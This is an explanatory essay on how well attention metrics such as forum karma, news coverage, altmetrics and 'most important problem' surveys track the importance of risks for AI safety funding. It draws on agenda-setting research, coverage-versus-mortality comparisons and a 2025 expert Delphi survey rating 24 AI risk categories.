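# Attention metrics as proxies for importance in AI safety prioritization

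## What attention metrics count and what importance means

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Funders and researchers in the field have to choose which problems to work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gathers the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sorts the research needs into seven policy areas. These include cyberattacks, biological weapons, chatbots that harm users' mental health, and AI systems that escape human control. A foundation with money for two grants, or a doctoral student with one thesis to write, cannot take on all seven, but either can easily see which topics other people are talking about.

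Slower filters such as peer review often come too late to help. Journals cannot keep up with the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and machine-learning researchers have largely moved to preprint servers, which post papers before peer review. Much AI safety discussion happens in even less formal places, such as LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI where many safety researchers post and comment on work. The EA Forum is the equivalent site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Readers on both sites vote posts up or down, and the weighted total is a post's karma. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the prices can serve as probabilities.

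A high number on any of these metrics can be a sign that the subject matters, depending on what the metric counts and what "matters" means.

### Counting attention

An attention metric measures how much notice something receives by counting votes, views, news articles, traders, papers or citations. These counts cover very different acts, from opening a post and closing it ten seconds later to building a year of research on it.

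Researchers who study scholarly publishing faced this problem with "altmetrics", online counts that some of them hoped would supplement or replace citations. Haustein, Bowman and Costas (2015), in *Interpreting "altmetrics"*, sort the acts being counted into accessing a work (viewing, downloading or saving it), appraising it (mentioning, rating or reviewing it) and applying it (using its methods, data or ideas to make something new). Engagement generally deepens from access to application, though they warn that the boundaries are fuzzy. A citation, for instance, can reflect real use of a paper or just a passing mention.

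For the signals that people in AI safety look at, a slightly different division is handier:

- Views count the people who opened something.
- Approval counts the people who liked it enough to vote for it, usually at the cost of one click.
- Participation counts the people who put in effort or money of their own, such as commenters or traders.
- Volume of output counts what people have produced about a subject: news stories, papers, citations.

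Attention and approval can vary separately. An infuriating post may get many views and comments but very little approval. On a prediction market, the number of traders is an attention metric, but the price is not. If 2,000 people trade a contract at 3 cents on the dollar, the event has a lot of attention but, in the traders' opinion, a small chance of happening.

Labels on metrics can also imply more than the data show. *Social media in scholarly communication* (2015) gives the example of ImpactStory, a service that reported online counts for research. ImpactStory attributed views of a paper's web page to the public and PDF downloads to scholars, guessing the type of reader from the file format.

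The company Altmetric combines many counts into a single score for each paper. In its formula, an article in the Washington Post adds more than a blog post, and a blog post adds more than a post on X. The company says the score "measures attention, not quality", and it added the word "Attention" to the score's name to make this clear to newcomers, as Digital Science's *The Altmetric Score is Now the Altmetric Attention Score* explains. Altmetric also cautions that the score misses discussion in email, private forums and journal clubs, and that it is only meaningful for comparing similar things, such as papers within one discipline. Both cautions apply to AI safety. Conversations inside AI companies leave few public traces, and a count of news stories about deepfakes is hard to compare with a count of technical papers about deceptive models.

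Another problem is that people vote on individual posts, not on the risks they discuss. A popular post about engineered pandemics may owe its votes to a famous author or a good joke. To measure attention to the risk itself, someone has to add up many posts, and the total then depends on how they define the category. A heading such as "misuse" will collect more articles than "misuse for cyberattacks" simply because it is broader.

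### Two meanings of importance

The importance of a risk is the expected harm from it, which depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. A 1% chance of a million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, twice the figure for a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths. The EU's AI Act likewise defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm.

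A funder with one more grant to give needs to know the marginal value of work on a problem, which is the good done by one more unit of money or labour, given what people are already doing. In a 2016 talk, *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority (how much the world should spend on a problem in total) from marginal priority (how much extra resources would help now). He gives the example of the first book on superintelligence, which mattered much more than the 101st would.

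*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expresses the idea as a formula. It multiplies the good that would come from solving the whole problem by the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, then divides by the effort already going in. (People in this field call the last term neglectedness.) Suppose one risk carries 100 units of expected harm and attracts $100 million a year, another carries 10 units and attracts $1 million, and doubling the spending on either would remove a tenth of its harm. The next $100 million spent on the larger risk would prevent 10 units of harm, or 0.1 per million dollars. The next $1 million spent on the smaller risk would prevent 1 unit. Additional money would therefore prevent ten times as much harm per dollar if spent on the smaller risk, even though that risk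 is a tenth as important.

AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children is a real example. The harm is grave and incidents have risen steeply, yet Casper and Mindermann describe the science as "comparatively mature" and say the main constraint lies in standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Some research problems remain open, notably how to make safeguards survive when someone retrains a downloadable model. But the marginal value of a grant depends on the kind of work it funds as well as the problem. A funder who pays only for new detection methods could reasonably rank the area high on expected harm and lower on the value of one more grant, while a funder who can pay for adoption might rank it high on both.

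The two senses are connected. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort produces about the same progress. If so, and if problems are about equally solvable, the value of the next dollar spent on a problem is proportional to the problem's expected harm divided by the money already spent on it. A planner who controlled the entire budget should then split it in proportion to expected harm, which is the ISO rule, because that split makes the last dollar equally useful everywhere. Someone who adds a little money to a budget that others have already spent should look for the problem whose funding falls furthest below its share. If funding had followed expected harm perfectly, ranking risks by size would not help that person choose. An attention metric could therefore be very good at showing which risks are large and still not help decide where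 to put the next grant.

*Our grantmaking process*, the published criteria of a fund for AI safety work, describes a marginal approach. The fund looks at how a project would use additional money, because a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might have no productive use for millions.

### What a proxy has to do

Nobody can measure expected harm or marginal value directly, and many of the harms have never happened. People therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they cannot measure. Economists use GDP growth as a proxy for economic progress, and 80,000 Hours calls such proxies "yardsticks" and hopes they will correlate with long-run social impact. Casper and Mindermann's glossary defines validity as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". An attention metric's validity needs to be checked against a benchmark of importance, which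 is a separate judgement such as an expert ranking or a later review.

A proxy for choosing among risks can be useful if it tends to rank more important items higher, even if it gets magnitudes wrong. It should also rank few of the most important items low, because a funder who reads only the top of the list will miss them. And it has to keep working after people start to rely on it. Voting takes little effort, so a funder who announces that funding will depend on votes gives every applicant a reason to solicit them.

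### Comparing two rankings

The usual way to test the ordering is rank correlation. Rank the same items once by attention and once by importance, take the difference d between the two ranks of each item, and compute Spearman's rho:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it hovers around 0 if they are unrelated. (The formula assumes no ties.) Ranks suit attention data because raw counts are often lopsided, and one viral post would otherwise swamp everything else.

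Here are five imaginary risks.

| Risk | Rank by attention | Rank by importance | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 14. With n = 5, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so rho = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, a weak positive correlation. Column d gives the attention gap, which is a risk's rank by attention minus its rank by importance. Risk A, with a gap of −2, gets more attention than its importance warrants, while Risk D, with a gap of +2, gets less. A funder who backed the top two risks by attention would choose A and B and miss D, the second most important.

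With so few items, a rho of 0.3 is also weak evidence. Five items have 120 possible orders, and 41 of those give a rho of 0.3 or more, so a random order would reach that level about a third of the time.

An attention metric can have a high Spearman's rho and still misplace the most important risk. Suppose attention ranks twenty risks correctly, except that it puts the most important one tenth and moves the next nine up a place each. The squared rank differences sum to 90 and rho is 0.93, yet anyone who read only the top five would miss the most important risk. How much this matters depends on how unequal the risks are. Cotton-Barratt argues that opportunities to do good are heavy-tailed, with much of the total value in a few exceptional ones. If so, a mistake at the top does far more harm than mistakes in the middle, so it helps to check which items a metric misranked as well as its reported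 correlation.

### Noise and independence

Both rankings contain error. The same post might earn twice the karma on a quieter day, and the same experts might reorder half their list a month later. Statisticians call the share of variation in a measure that reflects real differences, rather than random error, its reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

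observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If attention and importance truly correlate at 0.6, and the vote count has a reliability of 0.8 and the expert panel 0.5, a study should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.38. The formula is for ordinary correlation between scores and holds roughly for ranks. A modest result can therefore mean that attention is a poor guide to importance or that the experts disagreed, and only an estimate of the reliabilities can help separate the two. One way to estimate the panel's reliability is to split it in half and compare the halves. The standards body NISO (2016) devoted a working group to data quality in its altmetrics project and treated data quality as essential before anyone uses the metrics in practice.

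A metric can be reliable without measuring importance. For example, a page counter may be an almost perfectly reliable count of visits, but that count may have nothing to do with importance.

Noise lowers the correlation between expert scores and attention metrics, but errors that the two share raise it. Suppose an expert's score for each risk is half true importance and half familiarity, and a forum's vote total is half familiarity and half luck, with the three ingredients unrelated and equally variable. The scores and votes will correlate at 0.5 because both reflect familiarity, even though the votes contain no information about importance.

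The benchmark therefore has to be independent of the attention being tested, meaning that the judges' mistakes must have a different source from the crowd's. Experts and the public can still agree, since both may be responding to the same facts. Citations are a poor check on forum votes if the votes brought the paper its readers, and a later review by the same community is a doubtful check if the reviewers can see the original score. A panel that ranks the risks on stated criteria, without seeing any attention counts, comes closer to independence, though its members will have read the same news as everybody else.

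## How issues gain and lose public attention

One reason experts and forum voters may make the same errors is that they read the same news. In a process called agenda-setting, coverage of an issue leads people to regard it as important. Researchers have studied this since 1968, mostly with ordinary political issues such as unemployment, crime and pollution. They often use the term "salience" for an issue's prominence in people's minds or in public debate.

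### From coverage to concern

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first empirical study of agenda-setting, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, in 1972. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention the newspapers, news magazines and television news available there gave each issue. Across five main issues, the amount of prominent coverage each received correlated at about 0.97 with how often voters named it.

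That figure is extraordinary for social science, but it did not show what caused what. Editors may have covered what their readers already worried about. Events such as the Vietnam War could also have driven both the coverage and the worry. McCombs and Shaw compared only group totals, so they could not tell whether voters who saw more stories about an issue cared more about it.

A decade later, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) wrote in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* that extensive follow-up research had mostly produced confusion, and that scholars still disagreed about the direction of influence. To test this, the three researchers ran experiments in which they edited evening newscasts so that some viewers saw extra stories about a particular problem over a week. Those viewers generally came to rate the problem as more important.

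McCombs's later review, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 published studies and puts the vast majority of the correlations at 0.5 or better. In Pamplona, Spain, residents' concerns correlated with the leading local newspaper's coverage at 0.90, while in a mayoral election in Machida City, Japan, the correlation with press coverage was only 0.39. Heavy coverage sometimes fails altogether, as when months of stories about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not persuade most Americans that it was relevant to his performance in office.

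McCombs explains such differences by people's "need for orientation", which is high when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. Among people with a high need, the newspapers' ranking of issues correlated with their own at 0.68, compared with 0.29 among people with a low need. Coverage should therefore have the most influence on how people rank an issue when it is new, confusing and apparently serious.

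Shehata and Strömbäck (2013), in *Not (Yet) a New Era of Minimal Effects*, surveyed the same people in August 2010 and again just after Sweden's September election, which let them observe the order of events outside a laboratory. They also coded 1,158 political stories from seven national news outlets over the three weeks before the vote. To calculate each person's exposure to an issue, they multiplied how often the person used each outlet by the share of its stories about that issue, then added the results. For example, if immigration made up 10% of a newspaper's stories and 20% of a news bulletin's, someone who read the paper every day and watched the bulletin half the time would score 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

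Among 1,612 respondents, those exposed to more coverage of health insurance, immigration, education or the environment tended to rate that issue higher in September. This held after the researchers controlled for respondents' August ratings, political leaning, interest in politics, age and education. In a separate panel, the share of people who named health insurance as the most important issue rose from 1.1% to 4.2%. The share who named taxes, which got 3.3% of the coverage, fell from 9.5% to 3.4%.

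Unemployment was the only issue for which exposure to coverage made no detectable difference, even though it got the most coverage (16.4%). More than a third of respondents already named it as the top issue in August, and Shehata and Strömbäck think years of prominence had left little room for further effects. For three of the four affected issues, the influence of traditional news was weaker among people who used more online news sites, and it disappeared among those who regularly used more than two.

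This is better evidence than a single snapshot, but people chose their own newspapers, and someone who grew worried in late August may have started reading more. The amount of coverage also doesn't fully explain which issues showed an effect. The environment showed one with 5.2% of the coverage, while health care and crime did not with 5.1% each. The influence of traditional news seems to have lasted. *Still an Agenda Setter*, an analysis of 12 issues in Sweden from 1992 to 2014, found very little sign that it had weakened as people gained more media to choose from.

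A survey of which issues matter is a poor benchmark of importance if it is taken after a month of heavy coverage, because it partly measures the coverage.

### Coverage against the problems themselves

Agenda-setting would do little harm if news coverage followed the problems themselves. In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), G. Ray Funkhouser compared national news magazines' coverage of the decade's major issues with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country and with statistics on the problems. Coverage and opinion had a correlation of 0.78, but the statistics fitted much less well. Coverage of the Vietnam War, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did. In a companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), Funkhouser concluded that prominent issues had not necessarily deserved attention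 when they got it.

An early peak in coverage can be useful, because heavy coverage of a war while it is escalating warns readers. But in this case the coverage fell while the war was still growing, so a reader who judged the war by the number of articles would have thought the worst was over. One decade and a small set of issues can't establish how common this is, and counts of soldiers or demonstrations are rough measures of harm.

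### What the "most important problem" question measures

Funkhouser measured opinion with George Gallup's question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", which dates from the 1930s and is still the usual way to find out what the public thinks matters. Wlezien's *On the Salience of Political Issues* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005) argues that the answers mix up whether an issue is important with whether it is a problem. An issue is important to people if they care about it and it affects how they judge politicians, and it is a problem if they are not getting what they want. For example, schools may still be very important to a voter who is happy with them.

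In Wlezien's model, an issue's score as a problem is its importance to a person multiplied by the gap between what the person wants and what they have. The issue with the highest score is the person's "most important problem." Suppose a voter gives health care a weight of 0.5, the economy 0.3 and roads 0.2. The voter is slightly unhappy with health care and the economy (a gap of 1 each) and very unhappy with the roads (a gap of 5). The scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0, so the voter will tell Gallup that roads are the most important problem, although they matter least of the three. If the council then fixes the roads, the voter will answer "health care" next year, even though nothing about health care has changed.

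Wlezien tested this on American answers from 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators to measure problems with the economy and net dislike of Russia to measure problems with national security. Together they accounted for 73% of the variation over time in how many people named the economy, and just under 60% for foreign affairs. They also accounted for about 68% of the variation in all other answers, such as crime or education, though neither measures those problems. When the economy or the Cold War got worse, fewer people named other problems.

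Changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, and some of that must be survey error. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because there are fewer than thirty yearly observations, and two series that both drift over the decades can match partly by coincidence. But whatever the exact shares, if a survey question allows only one answer, fewer people will name an issue whenever another one gets worse.

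Asking people about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" only partly helps. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that the two questions drew strikingly similar answers. They concluded that an effective measure of issue importance "remains elusive".

Changing the place and time in the question has a much bigger effect. In September 2009, during a severe economic slump, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of the question (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

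| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey two months later produced much the same result, with mentions of global warming or the environment rising from 2% under the first wording to 21% under the last. That was the most common answer to the last wording, but someone who relied on the standard question would have concluded that Americans barely cared about the climate.

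Yeager and colleagues added "if nothing is done to stop it" to the last question because they suspected that some people leave a serious threat out of their forecast when they expect society to deal with it. The extra 11 percentage points for global warming fit that suspicion. A funder who wants to know how large a threat would be without further work should ask the last question, because the third measures the harm people expect to remain after others have acted.

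### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in many problems rises and falls in a regular sequence. His 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, which the blog Thingfinder quotes at length in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), sets out five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad situation exists and some specialists are alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually far worse at this point than by the time the public takes an interest. Downs gives racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.
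2. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem, and they are confident that a determined effort will solve it quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. It would take a lot of money, and also sacrifices by people who benefit from the current arrangements. Cars cause smog and congestion, but millions of people like having a car.
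4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of their minds, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes created during the excitement usually survive, however, and the issue gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

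Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. These generally hurt a minority (usually under 15% of the population), result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough in themselves to hold public interest. Riots held people's attention while they were on television every night, but interest in the underlying problems dropped sharply once the riots stopped.

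If Downs is right, attention is lowest when conditions are worst. When coverage drops in the fourth stage, it may be because people have learned how hard the problem is, but a funder could easily misread the drop as a sign that the problem is shrinking.

The evidence for the cycle is mixed. Downs argued mainly from the example of the environment, without systematic data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern across many policy areas by tracking organisational changes in the US federal government. It found cycles in which organisational activity peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. This supports Downs's point that a burst of attention creates institutions that outlast it, but it doesn't show whether the attention came when the problem was at its worst. Some issues also don't fade. Downs listed unemployment among the problems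 that hurt only a minority, yet it stayed at the top of the Swedish public's list from at least 2006 until the 2010 election.

Governments also go through cycles of attention. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied decades of US budgets, hearings and laws. They found that most budget lines barely change in most years, but very large changes happen far more often than a bell curve would predict. They argue that policymakers can concentrate on only a few subjects at a time, while committees, rules and established interests hold back change, so warnings about other subjects accumulate without a response. When one of those subjects finally gets attention, the government has years of neglect to make up for and tends to overshoot.

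Suppose a harm grows by one unit a year from 1 to 10, and an agency keeps its budget at 2 units for seven years before raising it to 12. The agency spends too little from the third year to the seventh and too much in the last three. Spending and harm would be clearly positively correlated over the decade, even though the spending would be wrong in almost every year.

### Limited room for problems

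Downs's fourth stage depends partly on a new issue pushing out the old one. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) presents a sociological model of this competition. In this model, public attention is scarce, and the places where people discuss problems, such as newspapers and legislatures, each have a finite "carrying capacity". A front page has space for a handful of stories and a committee has a limited number of days for hearings, however many serious problems there are. Problems therefore compete for space and need continuing drama to keep it.

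The result is a steep hierarchy, described in a summary by Geels and Penna (2015) that appears in the blog post *Celebrity status*. A few problems reach celebrity status, a larger group gets some attention because professionals and activists work to sustain it, and most get little. Hilgartner and Bosk also point out that attention in one arena increases attention in others. For example, a hearing gives reporters a story, and the story can lead to another hearing. High attention in both newspapers and legislatures is therefore not two independent signs that a problem is important.

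Because space in the news is limited, the number of stories about a subject can also fall for reasons unrelated to the subject. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), by the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, used this fact to test whether television coverage affected the US government's decisions to send disaster relief. The study covered about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002.

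Severe disasters get both more news coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison would not show whether coverage itself increases relief. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at what else was in the news when disasters happened. The Olympic Games, for example, take up airtime on a fixed schedule and don't affect how badly earthquake victims need help. Disasters during the Games were less likely to be covered by American network news and less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

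This is stronger causal evidence than the Swedish surveys, because whether a disaster coincides with the Games is close to random. It applies mainly to disasters that are borderline news, since an earthquake that kills 50,000 people will get coverage even during the opening ceremony. For the borderline disasters, the competing news changed where public money went as well as what viewers knew.

### Causes of death and their coverage

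Deaths are an unusually good benchmark for news coverage because governments count them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with how many articles mentioned each one in the New York Times, the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Coverage of accidents was roughly proportional, with 7.8% of the deaths and 9.7% of that paper's coverage.

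Despite the three outlets' different politics, their coverage was much more similar to one another's than to the death statistics, so adding more newspapers would not have corrected the mismatch. Acisu (2025), one of the article's authors, ran the same searches on more than 200 American news sources and got similar results. An older Our World in Data comparison, which Public Health Post's *Death Watch* describes, found the same pattern in the New York Times and the Guardian from 1999 to 2016.

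The terrorism figure is much less reliable than the general pattern. Only 16 people died from terrorism in the United States in 2023, so the ratio has a very small denominator. Acisu also explains that the searches picked up stories about terrorism in foreign conflicts, while the death count covered only the United States. If a tenth of the articles concerned terrorism in the United States, the ratio would drop to about 1,800. The homicide figure has a milder version of this problem, since its search terms include "shooting" and "killing", which also appear in war reporting.

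A single year's deaths can also be a bad estimate of expected harm. About 3,000 people died in the attacks of September 11, 2001. With that many deaths and the same share of coverage, the ratio for terrorism would be a little under 100. Terrorism would still get far too much coverage by this measure, but data from 2023 alone is not enough to estimate a risk that kills very few people in most years and thousands in a rare one. One year is enough for heart disease, which kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day.

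The skew may well affect what people believe. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. Worried people may seek out crime news. But in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen in the past year, even though it fell a lot over the whole period.

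An obvious reply to comparisons of news coverage with causes of death is that newspapers are supposed to report what is new. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) made this reply to the earlier comparison, pointing out that news is bound to distort reality because nothing unusual is happening in most places at most times. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) responds similarly to the recent comparison, saying that few readers want to hear that mortality rates are the same as yesterday. Our World in Data agrees that a newspaper that kept covering heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business, and it doesn't ask anyone to cover causes of death in proportion to the number of deaths.

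It seems right to defend newspapers by saying that editors choose stories because they are unusual. But if they do, the amount of coverage is a poor measure of a problem's size, because it mostly reflects how unusual the events were.

Our World in Data reports earlier research which found that changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in media coverage. This is evidence against the view that coverage might be a good guide to which risks have changed, even if it is a bad guide to which are largest. The view rests on the idea that news should tell readers something new. They already know that heart disease kills people, whereas ten deaths from an unknown virus could be the start of an enormous outbreak. But some large changes have no specific date on which to report them, such as the steep fall in childhood cancer deaths over the past 50 years.

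### Where the gaps should fall

These findings suggest which subjects will have large attention gaps, and in which direction.

Sudden harms are likely to get more attention than gradual ones. Downs's second stage usually needs a dramatic event, which a slow decline may never provide. A famine, for example, can kill people for months without any day being clearly worse than the one before. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage would have to kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American network news.

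Novel problems should get more attention than familiar ones, for the reason UnHerd and FlowingData give. But a problem the public has never discovered gets less attention than one it has grown tired of. In Downs's scheme, the most neglected problems are those still in the first stage, which are familiar to people in the field but would be new to everyone else.

Visible harms attract public attention more easily than hidden ones. Scientists had predicted the hole in the ozone layer on theoretical grounds, but it became news only when satellites produced pictures of it. Most of the public also took little notice of scientists' warnings about global warming until the summer of 1988, when people connected them with a severe heatwave and drought. Attention rose sharply that summer even though the underlying risk did not.

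The last prediction is that problems which make a good story will get more attention than technical ones. Journalists can describe a murder victim's name, face and family, but they tend to report deaths from common diseases as a statistic. Conflict also makes a story more compelling. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in the Washington Monthly on coverage of shootings, observes that journalists find it hard to build a compelling narrative around consensus. This is the least tested of the four predictions, because none of the studies above measured how technical an issue was. It is also hard to separate from the others, since dramatic events are usually sudden and visible as well as easy to describe.

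Some problems have nearly all the traits that make an issue easy to overlook. Antibiotic resistance builds up over decades, kills people in hospitals from infections that doctors used to cure, and takes some biology to explain. A plane crash is sudden, dramatic and easy to understand, and it is front-page news the next morning.

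## Expert rankings of AI risks compared with company disclosures

Unlike deaths from heart disease, most of the AI risks that worry people have no official record to check attention against, because the harm has not happened yet. The best substitute so far is the judgment of people who study the risks. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. They published the results in June 2026. Mostly the same team then checked which of the 24 risks large companies mention in public, and a related group did the same for US federal documents, so the lists can be compared risk by risk.

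### The 24 risks

The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks that Peter Slattery and colleagues collected from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into 24 categories. The categories include discrimination, loss of privacy, misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values) and the welfare of AI systems. An early version had 23 categories. The average framework mentioned only 34% of them, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, and no framework mentioned them all.

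Five of the categories matter most for what follows:

- Dangerous capabilities are abilities of AI systems, such as deception, hacking or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.
- Weapons and cyberattacks covers people deliberately using AI to hack, to build weapons or to cause mass harm.
- Competitive dynamics means companies or states racing to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.
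- Power centralization means that the people who control powerful AI gain a growing share of power and resources.
- False information covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently. (Deliberate disinformation has its own category.)

### How the experts rated severity

The panel for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included corporate risk managers, academics, policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Members needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from North America or Europe.

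Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had expertise in it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with anonymised comments, and could change their own ratings. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

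For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
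| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

If an expert gave the five severity levels 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the risk's mean severity would be 3.45 (0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5).

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, as Saeri and colleagues report them:

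| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization.

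### What the numbers can support

These probabilities are averages of experts' beliefs, and nobody has calibrated them against events. An average of 20% could mean that everyone said 20%, or that half the panel said 40% and the other half said zero. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the extremes, especially for unprecedented risks such as misalignment.

The experts' probability estimates may well be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasts from tournaments have ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although they used a far stricter definition (around 800 million deaths rather than 1 million). The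 survey's definition also counts a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, even if nobody dies.

Overestimating some risks more than others distorts a ranking more than overestimating all of them equally. If every expert doubled every probability, the order would stay the same. But a different group of people rated each risk, so if specialists in environmental harm are more alarmed about their own subject than specialists in transparency are about theirs, environmental harm will rank too high.

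The intervals are also too wide to rank the risks precisely. The interval for power centralization contains the estimates for all five risks in the table. Dangerous capabilities probably carries a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, since the gap is 8.7 points and its margin of error is about 6.6 if the two groups of raters are treated as independent. But the data don't show whether dangerous capabilities ranks above competitive dynamics or power centralization. The intervals account only for which experts happened to take part, not for any mistake the experts shared.

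Mean severity also differs from expected harm, because each step on the scale counts as one point but the steps cover vastly different amounts of damage. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people has a mean severity of 3. So does a risk with an even chance of causing no harm or killing more than a million people, although the second risk's expected death toll is at least 10,000 times as high.

The probability of catastrophe is therefore the better guide to expected harm, and it ranks the risks somewhat differently. Under business as usual, this probability is about 17% for misalignment and about 14% for governance failure (rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI). Both figures are higher than the one for false information, yet neither risk is in the top five by mean severity.

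None of this measures the marginal value of work on a risk, including the difference between the scenarios. With mitigation, the chance of catastrophe falls by 10 points for both competitive dynamics (to 7%) and dangerous capabilities (to 12%), but Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks with the highest starting figures had the most room to fall. They also didn't ask what the mitigations would cost or which ones would work. An expert survey of 105 research areas comes closer to measuring marginal value.

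### When experts say what concerns them

At the end of the survey, Saeri and colleagues showed all 272 experts all 24 risks and asked them to pick the three they were "most concerned about causing harm" over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world, tied at 21.6%.

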